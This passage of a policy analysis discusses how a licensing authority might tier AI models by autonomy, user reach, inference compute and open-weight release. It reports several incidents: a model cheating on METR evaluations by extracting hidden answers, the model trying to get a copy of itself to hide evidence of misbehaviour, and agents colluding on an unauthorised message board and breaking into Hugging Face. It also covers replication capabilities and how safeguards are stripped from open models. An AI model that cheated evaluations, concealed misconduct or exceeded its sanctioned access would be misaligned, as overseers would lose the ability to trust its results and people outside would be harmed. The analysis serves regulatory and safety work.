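A model can rank high on one measure of autonomy and low on others. For example, a bank might require an employee to approve every change made by a coding model that can finish a two-day project alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the opposite case, a simple agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision. If a law put "highly autonomous" models in a higher tier without defining the term, each developer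 could choose the meaning that suited it.

### The time horizon as a tier trigger

The best-known measure of task length is the 50% time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR records how often the model finishes each task and calculates the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the hours are human working time, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean the model can run for ten hours.

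METR has already used this measure to judge risk. In November 2025, it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR used this estimate as part of its case that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and escapes control.

The measure worked much less well on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. The table shows how the scoring would affect Sol's tier under a hypothetical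 rule that puts models with a horizon above 40 hours in a higher tier.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Tier under a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lower |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Higher |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Higher |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If an authority used the upper end of the range, as it might for an uncertain compute estimate, Sol's tier would still depend on the exact wording of the rule. The upper end under the standard method is 40 hours, which would meet a threshold of "40 hours or more" but not one of "more than 40 hours".

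Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it did not do, although finding exploits is itself a worrying skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Fixing the bugs and rerunning the tasks would be better, though a capable model may find new bugs.

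METR's standard method would also create a bad incentive in a licensing regime. The more a model cheats, the lower its measured horizon, so a developer could end up in a lower tier because its model was less trustworthy. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so even an honest evaluator could change the tier by accident. An authority should fix the wording in advance, treat a test with a high rate of cheating as invalid, and place the model in the higher tier until there is a valid result.

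Even without cheating, a 40-hour threshold would be hard to defend. If the longest tasks take a person about a day, any horizon above that is an extrapolation. A model can also complete some tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. Suppose a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h ÷ (h + t). A model with an 11.3-hour horizon would then finish about 22% of 40-hour tasks. This curve is only an illustration, but any gradual decline in success would have a similar effect. The tasks also all involve software, so the results are weak evidence of how long a model could work alone at, say, running a business or a laboratory.

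Better scaffolding can also make a measured horizon out of date. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside scaffolding raised the average success rate on a well-known set of programming tasks by almost 40% in late 2024, although this advantage later shrank.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for that ability. It based this judgment on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This suggests that a time horizon is more useful as a reason to look closely at a model than as a tier boundary. An authority could require a full assessment of any model whose upper time-horizon estimate exceeds eight hours, then use the assessment to assign the tier. The authority would also need evaluators who are free to publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR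 reports no changes to its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Whether a model could keep running on its own

Persistence is the sense of autonomy closest to the fear of losing control of AI. To survive an attempt to shut it down, a model would probably need copies of itself on computers its operator does not control. Barnett and colleagues give autonomous replication as an example of an ability that should trigger a fixed response, such as halting development.

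AISI tests for parts of this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access to them.

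These figures overstate how close the models were to escaping. AISI ran simplified tasks in a sealed environment, often with simulated versions of banks and cloud providers. In a real attempt, the model would also have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Repeated attempts would improve its chances but also give defenders more opportunities to detect it.

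AISI's results are more useful for ruling a model out of a tier than for putting it in one. AISI argues that a model which cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a model which can do them all could. An authority could therefore use the tasks as a screen and give an end-to-end test, on a sealed network, only to models that complete them all. But the screen depends on AISI's assumptions about how a model would replicate. A model that broke into other people's servers would not have to buy computing power, and one with a human accomplice would not have to pass an identity check.

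Other evidence is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two 2025 studies of replication and calls the evidence speculative. It rates one as weak evidence that models can replicate and the other, which tested many separate subtasks, as weak evidence that they cannot. Neither study showed a model sustaining replication through realistic obstacles without human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) concluded that loss of control would require a model to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, which systems at the time could not do. Most of this evidence comes from models that are now at least a year old, so it is a poor basis for exempting a new one.

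A model also needs some tendency to resist its operator. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, while cautioning that the results do not assess real-world risk. However, the incidents OpenAI shared for METR's evaluation of Sol included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, but said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A tier rule should therefore depend on whether a model could keep running against its operator's wishes, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it would not try.

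### Aguirre's combination of three properties

In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, rather than from autonomy alone. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a capable general model that only answers questions is passive, and a personal assistant can be general and autonomous but not very capable. He considers all of these easier to manage and would let their developers avoid the strictest legal liability.

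Aguirre focuses on the combination for two main reasons. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that it makes people so effective, and that a machine with all three properties could replace people entirely instead of serving as their tool. He also expects such a system to be hard to control. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group with which Aguirre is affiliated, describes in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) a system that could deceive people, make long-term plans and pursue goals that by default include preserving itself and acquiring resources.

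The institute's version of his tiers counts how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree.

| Risk tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approval of an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm |
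| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets specifications, including controllability |
| RT-4 | Exceeds Aguirre's compute limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. Strong generality means having a wide range of uses, including tasks the developer did not train for. Strong autonomy means carrying out tasks with many steps, or complex real-world actions, without significant human oversight. Under these definitions, the institute placed the protein-folding system AlphaFold in RT-1 because it was intelligent but narrow and not autonomous. It also placed GPT-3 in RT-1 because it was general but not very competent, and OpenAI's o3 in RT-2 because it was both general and intelligent.

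Frontier models are now general and match experts at the tasks the models do best, so autonomy decides whether they belong in RT-2 or RT-3. GPT-5.6 Sol would almost certainly be in RT-3, because even METR's lowest estimate is that it can finish many-step tasks that take a person more than 11 hours. Other leading models would also be in RT-3. This would suit Aguirre, who wants to steer developers away from such systems. No developer has produced the kind of proof that RT-3 requires before deployment. Grouping these models in one tier would be less helpful to an authority that wanted to distinguish between them.

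Counting the properties also gives each one the same weight. An expert virology model with no autonomy and no other use would be in RT-1, although it could help someone make a pathogen. Aguirre accepts that such a model should probably be in a higher tier. He acknowledges that pushing one property very far tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to make autonomous. If so, RT-2 would offer little protection, because a user could move a model into RT-3 by connecting it to tools. His definition partly addresses this by treating a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it autonomous.

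### Permissions as licence conditions

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capabilities. Its scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and work with the user, who can take over at any time |
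| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking the user for advice |
| 4 | Approver | Involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Acts alone, while the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

One objection to using such a scale for tiers is that permissions are set for each deployment. An operator can turn a level 3 agent into a level 5 agent in a day by changing its settings, without any new training. Other companies can also widen what an agent can do. AISI examined over 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools and found that those published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let agents take actions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. A tier based on the permissions at release could soon be wrong even if the developer does nothing.

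A licensing authority could write an agent's permissions into the licence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes something similar, a certificate from an outside body that caps an agent's level of autonomy for a particular model, set of tools and working environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate. A licence could likewise forbid an agent to spend money or rent computing power without a named person's approval, and require the operator to keep logs and to notify the authority before lifting either restriction.

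This answers the objection for operators who hold a licence and whose logs the authority can inspect. It does not help if someone steals the model, and it depends on people taking approvals seriously. The essay notes that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the user only has to click "approve". A user who receives 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each.

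Checking the level is also difficult. The essay suggests testing an agent first with no user help, then adding help in stages until it succeeds, and basing its level on the help it needed. But an incompetent agent with permission to do anything would need a lot of help and get a low level, so the authority would also have to examine the agent's actual permissions.

Aguirre describes a stronger form of enforcement, in which chips need fresh permission after each small amount of computation. An authority could then stop a model almost immediately by withholding permission. But this system measures only computation, so it cannot show whether a person approved the model's actions.

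Permissions therefore work better as conditions of a licence than as the basis for a tier. The tier should reflect the most autonomous use anyone could make of the model without retraining it, since an operator's settings do not change that. Two firms running the same model would then be in the same tier, but the one that requires human approval for payments might face lighter monitoring until it dropped that requirement. Where possible, the conditions should require technical barriers, such as withholding payment credentials or internet access, because agents do not always respect the limits of their task. In a July 2026 cyber evaluation, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

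## Counting users and internal use

A model's reach is the number of people, firms and other systems that use it. The same fault can do more harm in a model with more users. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, it would do so about once every three years at 1,000 conversations a day, but 100 times a day at 100 million conversations a day. A fault in a widely used model can also affect many organisations at once. If 10,000 employers all screened applicants with the same model, a person it wrongly rejected could not get around the error by applying to another of those employers.

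Reach is much weaker evidence about the risk of a single catastrophic misuse, because one user is enough to cause it. More users make it more likely that at least one is malicious. If one person in 10 million would try to make a pathogen and a model's users were a random sample of the population, a model with 45 million users would have about a 99% chance of having at least one such user, while a model with 1,000 users would have a 0.01% chance. But someone who wants a weapon would look for the most helpful model or the one with the weakest safeguards, rather than pick one at random, and that model may have few users.

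A user count is also zero until release, so an authority cannot use it to decide whether to approve a training run. In the hypothetical three-tier scheme, the number of users would be a reasonable ground for extra Tier 2 conditions, such as faster incident reports, but a poor ground for assigning Tier 3.

### Registered users under the EU AI Act

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model as a systemic risk. Two of them concern reach. The first is the model's impact on the EU's internal market, which is presumed to be high once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The second is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no threshold.

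Even business users are hard to count if a developer sells through resellers. Suppose a developer has 9,000 business customers of its own in the EU, and cloud companies sell access to the same model to 6,000 businesses. The total is 9,000 if all of the resellers' customers also have accounts with the developer, and 15,000 if none do. The developer cannot work out the total because it sees only its own accounts. An authority could find the overlap by having resellers submit their customers' tax numbers.

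A chatbot company cannot properly demand a unique identifying number from each user, so its account totals may not match the number of people using the chatbot. One person may have both a work account and a personal one, and another may use the chatbot without registering. Users are even harder to count when a model is embedded in another company's product. If a travel company builds a model into an app with three million customers, the model's developer may see one registered business user and no end users. Developers that publish their weights can count downloads, but a download may sit unused on a laptop or serve a million people from a company's servers.

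The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, leaves much of the user counting to the firm. According to Prighter's copy of its annex, the firm must avoid counting people twice when they use several devices, and must explain its method and any risk of error. These rules are a sensible minimum, but they would not help a developer count users it cannot observe.

### The 45 million threshold in the Digital Services Act

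The best evidence on whether a user threshold works comes from another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines. A service with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about 10% of the population, faces extra duties once the Commission designates it as "very large". Services must publish their count every six months.

The law leaves most of the method open. The Commission issued guidance in January 2023 but has never adopted a binding method for designation, although the DSA allows it to (Garot, 2026, *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*). Zalando, an online fashion shop, challenged its designation partly on this ground, arguing that firms using different methods would be treated unequally.

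Zalando sells its own stock and hosts other sellers. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA, so only people exposed to the other sellers' listings should count. Zalando put them at about 30 million, based on the value of those sellers' sales. The Commission counted all the site's users, more than 83 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) explains why the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, accepted the higher figure. When Zalando and another seller offered the same product, both offers appeared on one page, and shoppers learned who was selling only after choosing details such as a size. Zalando could not separate users who had seen other sellers' information from those who had not, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed.

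The same rule would settle many disputes about embedded models. If an office software company with 60 million users adds a model to its menus and keeps no record of who uses the model, the authority could count all 60 million, which would give the company a reason to keep the record.

The court also defined an active recipient broadly. Garot reports that a service must count people who never registered, bought anything or accepted cookies, as long as they were exposed to the content it hosts. The service may leave out accidental visits, and should leave out bots where possible. The EU AI Act's count of registered users would miss anyone who uses a chatbot without an account.

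The court tolerated overcounting because designation depends on crossing a threshold, not on an exact number. That reasoning works for Zalando only because the dispute was over which people to count, and the court had already settled that. If a service has 40 million users but reports 50 million, the overcount determines its tier. Brandstätter (2026) makes a similar point in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* about smaller and hybrid services, which could fall on either side of the threshold depending on the counting method.

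### The rulings on supervisory fees

Very large services also pay the Commission an annual fee in proportion to their users, so a platform that overcounts by 20% pays part of its competitors' share. The Commission doubted that the platforms' own figures were comparable, so for the 2023 fees it estimated every platform's users by a single method, using data from the analytics companies SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached the method to each fee decision.

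Meta and TikTok sued, and the General Court annulled the decisions in September 2025. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted both the common method and the outside data, but held that the Commission should have put the method in a delegated act, which requires it to consult national experts and lets the European Parliament and the Council object. The court left the fees in place for the time being and gave the Commission a year to correct the form. Garot counts the year from the judgment, but Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) counts it from when the judgment becomes final, which an appeal would delay.

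The court also held that the user count must mean the same thing throughout the DSA. Garot infers that the Commission now has to adopt one binding method for both designation and fees. At the end of July 2026, more than three years after the first designations, Zalando's appeal and the Commission's appeals in the fee cases were still pending. A licensing authority should therefore adopt its counting method in the proper legal form before it classifies any developer, because otherwise a developer can get a correct count overturned on procedural grounds.

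### ChatGPT's designation

The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The extra duties that follow apply by January 2027 and include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being, which are harms that grow with the number of users.

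The number of users had passed the threshold long before designation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. The figure rose to 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025, according to The Star's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). Designation came 11 months after that period ended, and the duties will apply about four months after designation. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, an increase of more than half in a year.

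Deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is probably took longer than counting its users, because 120.4 million is far above the threshold. In April 2026 a Commission spokesman was still saying that language models might fall under the DSA case by case. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web.

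The published figure for ChatGPT covers only people who use its search feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these people are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU. Leaving out the rest made no difference in ChatGPT's case, but it could for a smaller chatbot whose users rarely search the web.

The six-month average adds another delay. A service with monthly counts of 20, 29, 38, 47, 56 and 65 million averages 42.5 million, which is below the threshold even though the last three counts are above it. For products that grow as fast as ChatGPT search did in its first year, an authority should use the latest month or require a forecast.

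### Internal use and the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents with no customers broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

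OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also attributes the attack to the company's agents. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. No measure of reach would have warned an authority, because there were no registered users.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, does not count users, and internal use cannot raise a developer's tier. But once a developer is in one of the two upper tiers, many of its duties cover internal use. A large developer's risk framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally and whether to deploy it. The verification organisation that a very large developer hires must also assess the risks of internal use, and report at least every six months.

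Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, which include "loss of control" of a frontier model. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill does not exclude losses of control during testing, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified if the model was above the compute threshold. However, the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened, so a developer that monitors its agents badly can report later. If OpenAI reached that point on 20 July, it could have waited until 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

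A licensing regime could make internal use a trigger by itself. For instance, a developer might need a Tier 2 licence before it runs agents that can use the internet without a person approving each action, or before it has a model do a large share of its AI research. Both triggers depend on what the developer lets the model do, so the authority would need access to internal logs to enforce them.

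### Inference compute as a measure of reach

Inference compute includes both customer and internal use. The table applies the earlier rule of two operations per active parameter per token to a model with 49 billion active parameters. The usage figures are invented.

| Use of the model | Registered users | Tokens | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot for one day, at 5,000 tokens per user | 86 million | 4.3 × 10^11 | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
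| 100,000 internal agents for one day, at 50 tokens a second each | 0 | 4.3 × 10^11 | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| One long answer about a pathogen | 1 | 10,000 | 9.8 × 10^14 FLOP |

The first two cases fall at opposite ends of a ranking by user count, although the model does the same amount of work in both. Measuring inference compute would reveal a laboratory that had moved most of its chips to automated research. It would not detect the third case, which uses about a forty-millionth of the chatbot's daily compute.

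Developers and cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business offer their customers and found that all four record the tokens used in each request. It rates this accounting as usable now because commercial tools exist, but the rating doesn't show that a regulator could trust the results. An authority would also need each model's number of active parameters to convert tokens into operations.

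The records are weakest in the same cases where user counts are weakest. Ansari's ratings leave out models that people run on their own hardware, where no provider sees the requests. A developer's internal use on its own chips raises a similar problem, because there is no customer to bill and no outside company has a copy of the logs. Ansari also finds that none of the 20 monitoring and control methods he studied is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

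Inference compute can also change while the number of users stays the same. If a developer replaced its chatbot's model with one that had a fifth of the active parameters, inference compute would fall by 80% even if the same people asked the same questions. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but a model that reasons at length before answering uses many more tokens per user. The four providers already record reasoning tokens separately, so an authority could exclude them when estimating how many people a model reaches and include them when estimating how much work it does.

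No regime yet attaches duties to inference compute. Ansari checked the EU AI Act, the Biden administration's revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none addresses it. He thinks this is mainly because they were built on the assumption that a model's abilities come from one long training run by an identifiable developer. Inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, often sent by other software, and monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. An authority could avoid much of this intrusion by asking only for monthly totals, divided into customer and internal use.

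Even those totals would not have revealed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. At the speed assumed in the table, 1,200 agents would use about 1% as much compute as the chatbot. A threshold low enough to include them would also include a lot of ordinary software testing, so for small groups of agents the authority would have to rely on rules about internet access and monitoring.

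## Open-weight release as a reason for a higher or lower tier

User counts, token records and internal logs depend on a developer or cloud company that runs the model and keeps records. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, anyone can download, run and modify the model without telling anybody. A licensing regime has to specify whether open-weight release raises a model's tier, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

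### Five levels of access

A developer can give outsiders increasing levels of access to a model, up to releasing its weights. The licensing authority loses some control at each level, and most of it when the weights are released.

| Access | Who holds the weights | What the authority can still order |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | Limits on internal use, more tests, a delay in release |
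| Hosted service | The developer and its cloud companies | New filters, limits on who may use the model, withdrawal |
| Fine-tuning through a service | The developer and its cloud companies | The same, plus checks on customers' training data and deletion of their versions |
| Weights shared with partners | The developer and named partners | Security at each partner and deletion of copies, though a hidden copy may survive |
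| Weights published | Anyone | Duties on hosting companies and on the developer's later models |

In June 2026 the US government twice changed who could use a hosted model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners. OpenAI's chief executive reportedly told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

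Neither order would have worked on a published model. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, takes up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Someone with a one-gigabit connection could download it in about three and a half hours, so an order to take it down the next morning would come too late. Running it would take about 24 H100 chips, which would rent for $43 an hour at the price Heim assumes.

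An authority can still influence how ordinary businesses use a model after its weights are published, because many of them use open models through a hosting company. Airbnb, for example, says it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Duties on hosts would not apply to someone who planned an attack and ran the model on rented or privately owned chips.

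### The case for a higher tier

The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban users. Once the weights are published, users can run the model without the filters or bans and undo the refusals with a little more training. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

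A safeguard may last longer if it keeps the model from learning the dangerous ability in the first place. A developer could leave certain virology papers out of the training data, for example. A user would then have to train the model on the subject, not just undo its refusals. An authority could give credit for this after its evaluators had tried to restore the ability on a fixed budget, perhaps $50,000 of chip time. The evaluators should also let the model search the web and read documents, since a model that has never learned a procedure may still explain one it is given. This approach suits biology better than cyberattack, because a model that can find and repair flaws in software already has most of the ability needed to exploit them.

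Publication also makes misuse harder to detect. A company that hosts a model can notice and report a suspicious series of requests, but with a published model, the attack itself may be the first sign of misuse. Even lawful use is hard to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

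Users can also make a published model more capable. Suppose better scaffolding raised a model's success rate on simulated attacks by a relative 40%, about the gain AISI once measured on programming tasks. A model that completed 40% of the attacks at release would then complete 56%. The developer of a hosted model could respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. For a published model, the authority has to judge before release how much more capable other people might make it over the following years.

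These arguments matter only for models that can do something dangerous. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia also write that openness alone does not determine a system's risk. A weak translation model does not become more capable because it lacks safeguards, so openness is a poor reason to move every published model to a higher tier.

### The case for a lower tier

Outside researchers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, study its internal workings and publish what they find. This matters to a licensing authority because much of the evidence about dangerous models otherwise comes from the firms that sell them. In the *Recommendations* from its 2024 review of open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that a ban on publication would cut off evidence the government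 needed to judge the risks.

Publishing a model's weights also increases competition. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Lower prices and free downloads help small firms, nonprofits and countries that cannot afford to train their own models.

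The June export order shows why poorer countries might want weights rather than a subscription. The order targeted foreign users, but customers everywhere lost two leading models with little warning. A country that runs a published model on its own chips does not face that risk. But it still depends on the developer for the next version, and the two House committees accuse China of publishing models in order to make other countries dependent on it.

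Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions on open models are more dangerous than the models, because restrictions would let officials favour some developers and interfere with access to information. It also notes that when leaders of closed-model companies call open models risky, they are criticising their competitors.

Most of these benefits do not require developers to publish the most dangerous models. A clinic or a small software firm would benefit nearly as much from a model slightly below the capability threshold. This does not resolve the concern about concentrated power, because a rule that kept only the most capable models closed would leave those models with a few companies and governments. A higher tier need not mean a ban, though. If developers who give their models away cannot afford the tests, the authority could pay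 for the tests instead of waiving them.

### The marginal-risk test

Supporters of open weights often argue that an authority should consider only the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and books:

Marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not

The comparison should be based on what a malicious person can actually obtain. If a closed model could explain how to make a pathogen but its developer's safeguards reliably prevent this, an open-weight model with the same ability would add a great deal of risk, even though the ability is not new. The open-weight model would add much less risk if people could easily get past the closed model's safeguards.

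The test is reasonable for a single release but works badly for a series. Suppose a novice using only the internet has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon, and the authority allows any release that adds less than one percentage point to that chance. Ten developers each publish a model that adds half a point. Every release passes because the authority compares it with a baseline that includes the earlier models, but together the releases raise the novice's chance to 6%.

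The test also rewards developers for publishing second. The first to publish a model with a new dangerous ability adds a lot of risk, while a rival that publishes an equivalent model a week later adds almost none. A developer that was refused permission could wait for someone in another country to publish first.

A fixed baseline would stop the risk from growing unnoticed. OpenAI's definition of High ability in biology already uses one, comparing models with the tools of 2021. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, seems to do something similar. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if the public can get it from a source "other than a foundation model", so another model's answers would not count toward the baseline. But for help with weapons, the definition covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue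 that any help that a published model can provide is publicly available. The bill should rule out foundation models as a public source in both places.

The drawback of a fixed baseline is that an authority may refuse a model when an equally dangerous one is already on thousands of computers, which harms the developer and protects almost nobody. The authority could instead use the fixed baseline to assign the tier and the current one to decide whether to refuse publication, while limiting the total increase in risk it allows through its own approvals. In the example, a limit of two points would have stopped the series after four releases.

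Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the NTIA review's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". A licensing authority would usually have to compare test scores and expert estimates, and it should say so in its reasons.

### Rules that mention open weights

The EU gives open-weight models a limited exemption from its rules for general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission, their developers do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The reasoning is that publishing the weights, together with information about the model's design and use, already provides much of the transparency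 that the documents would.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires companies with many users to get special permission, does not qualify. The developer can still check users' identities and restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate unfairly.

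A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption completely, so open weights never reduce a developer's safety duties in the EU. Crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore adds more duties for the developer of an open model than for the developer of a closed one, because the open developer takes on the documentation duties as well as the safety duties. For a model as close to the threshold as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a difference of a few per cent in the compute estimate could determine whether both sets of duties apply.

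The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, since rescinded, treated published weights more leniently. It was an export control meant to keep chips and advanced models from rival states rather than to make models safe. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the weights of certain closed models, which began at 10^26 operations according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. The rule did not control published weights, but it covered some models that other firms built from them with extensive further training.

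According to the National Law Review, the rule also exempted closed models trained with less compute than the most advanced open model. The threshold for closed models was therefore 10^26 operations or the compute used to train that open model, whichever was larger. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models up to that size would also have been exempt.

It makes sense to stop controlling a closed model once anyone can download an equivalent one. But the rule compared models by training compute, and models trained with equal compute can differ in ability. If a developer wasted half its compute training an open-weight model, publishing that model could have lifted controls on much better closed models. Read literally, the rule would also have let a foreign developer loosen an American export control by publishing a large model. Comparing models by capability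 tests would avoid the first problem but not the second.

The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. A developer that first offered a model as a hosted service and later published its weights would therefore have to issue a second report if the release called for a new risk assessment. The bill lets the developer publish this report at the same time as the weights, so the government could first read about the risks when it was too late to prevent the release. The bill's emergency power to suspend work on a model would not help, because an order to the developer has no effect on copies that other people hold. Requiring the report 60 days before the weights are published would fix this without creating a licence.

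Publishing weights does not raise a developer's tier under the FRONTIER Act or California's SB 53. It could indirectly lower the tier under both, because the stricter duties depend on revenue, and a developer that gives its model away will usually earn less. For example, if two firms each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and one earns $600 million a year selling access while the other publishes the weights and earns $100 million a year from support contracts, California's stricter duties apply only to the first.

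### What followed the 2024 US review

NTIA (2024) found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended leaving the models then available unrestricted and monitoring for new risks.

NTIA wanted the government to be ready to act on its monitoring by listing specific risks, choosing indicators for each, setting thresholds and preparing responses in advance. Possible responses included requiring a licence before release and allowing the public to use certain models only through a hosted service. NTIA thought such limits would need significant evidence of risk because they would heavily burden developers of open models. It also wanted the government to test closed models for early warning of what open models would soon be able to do.

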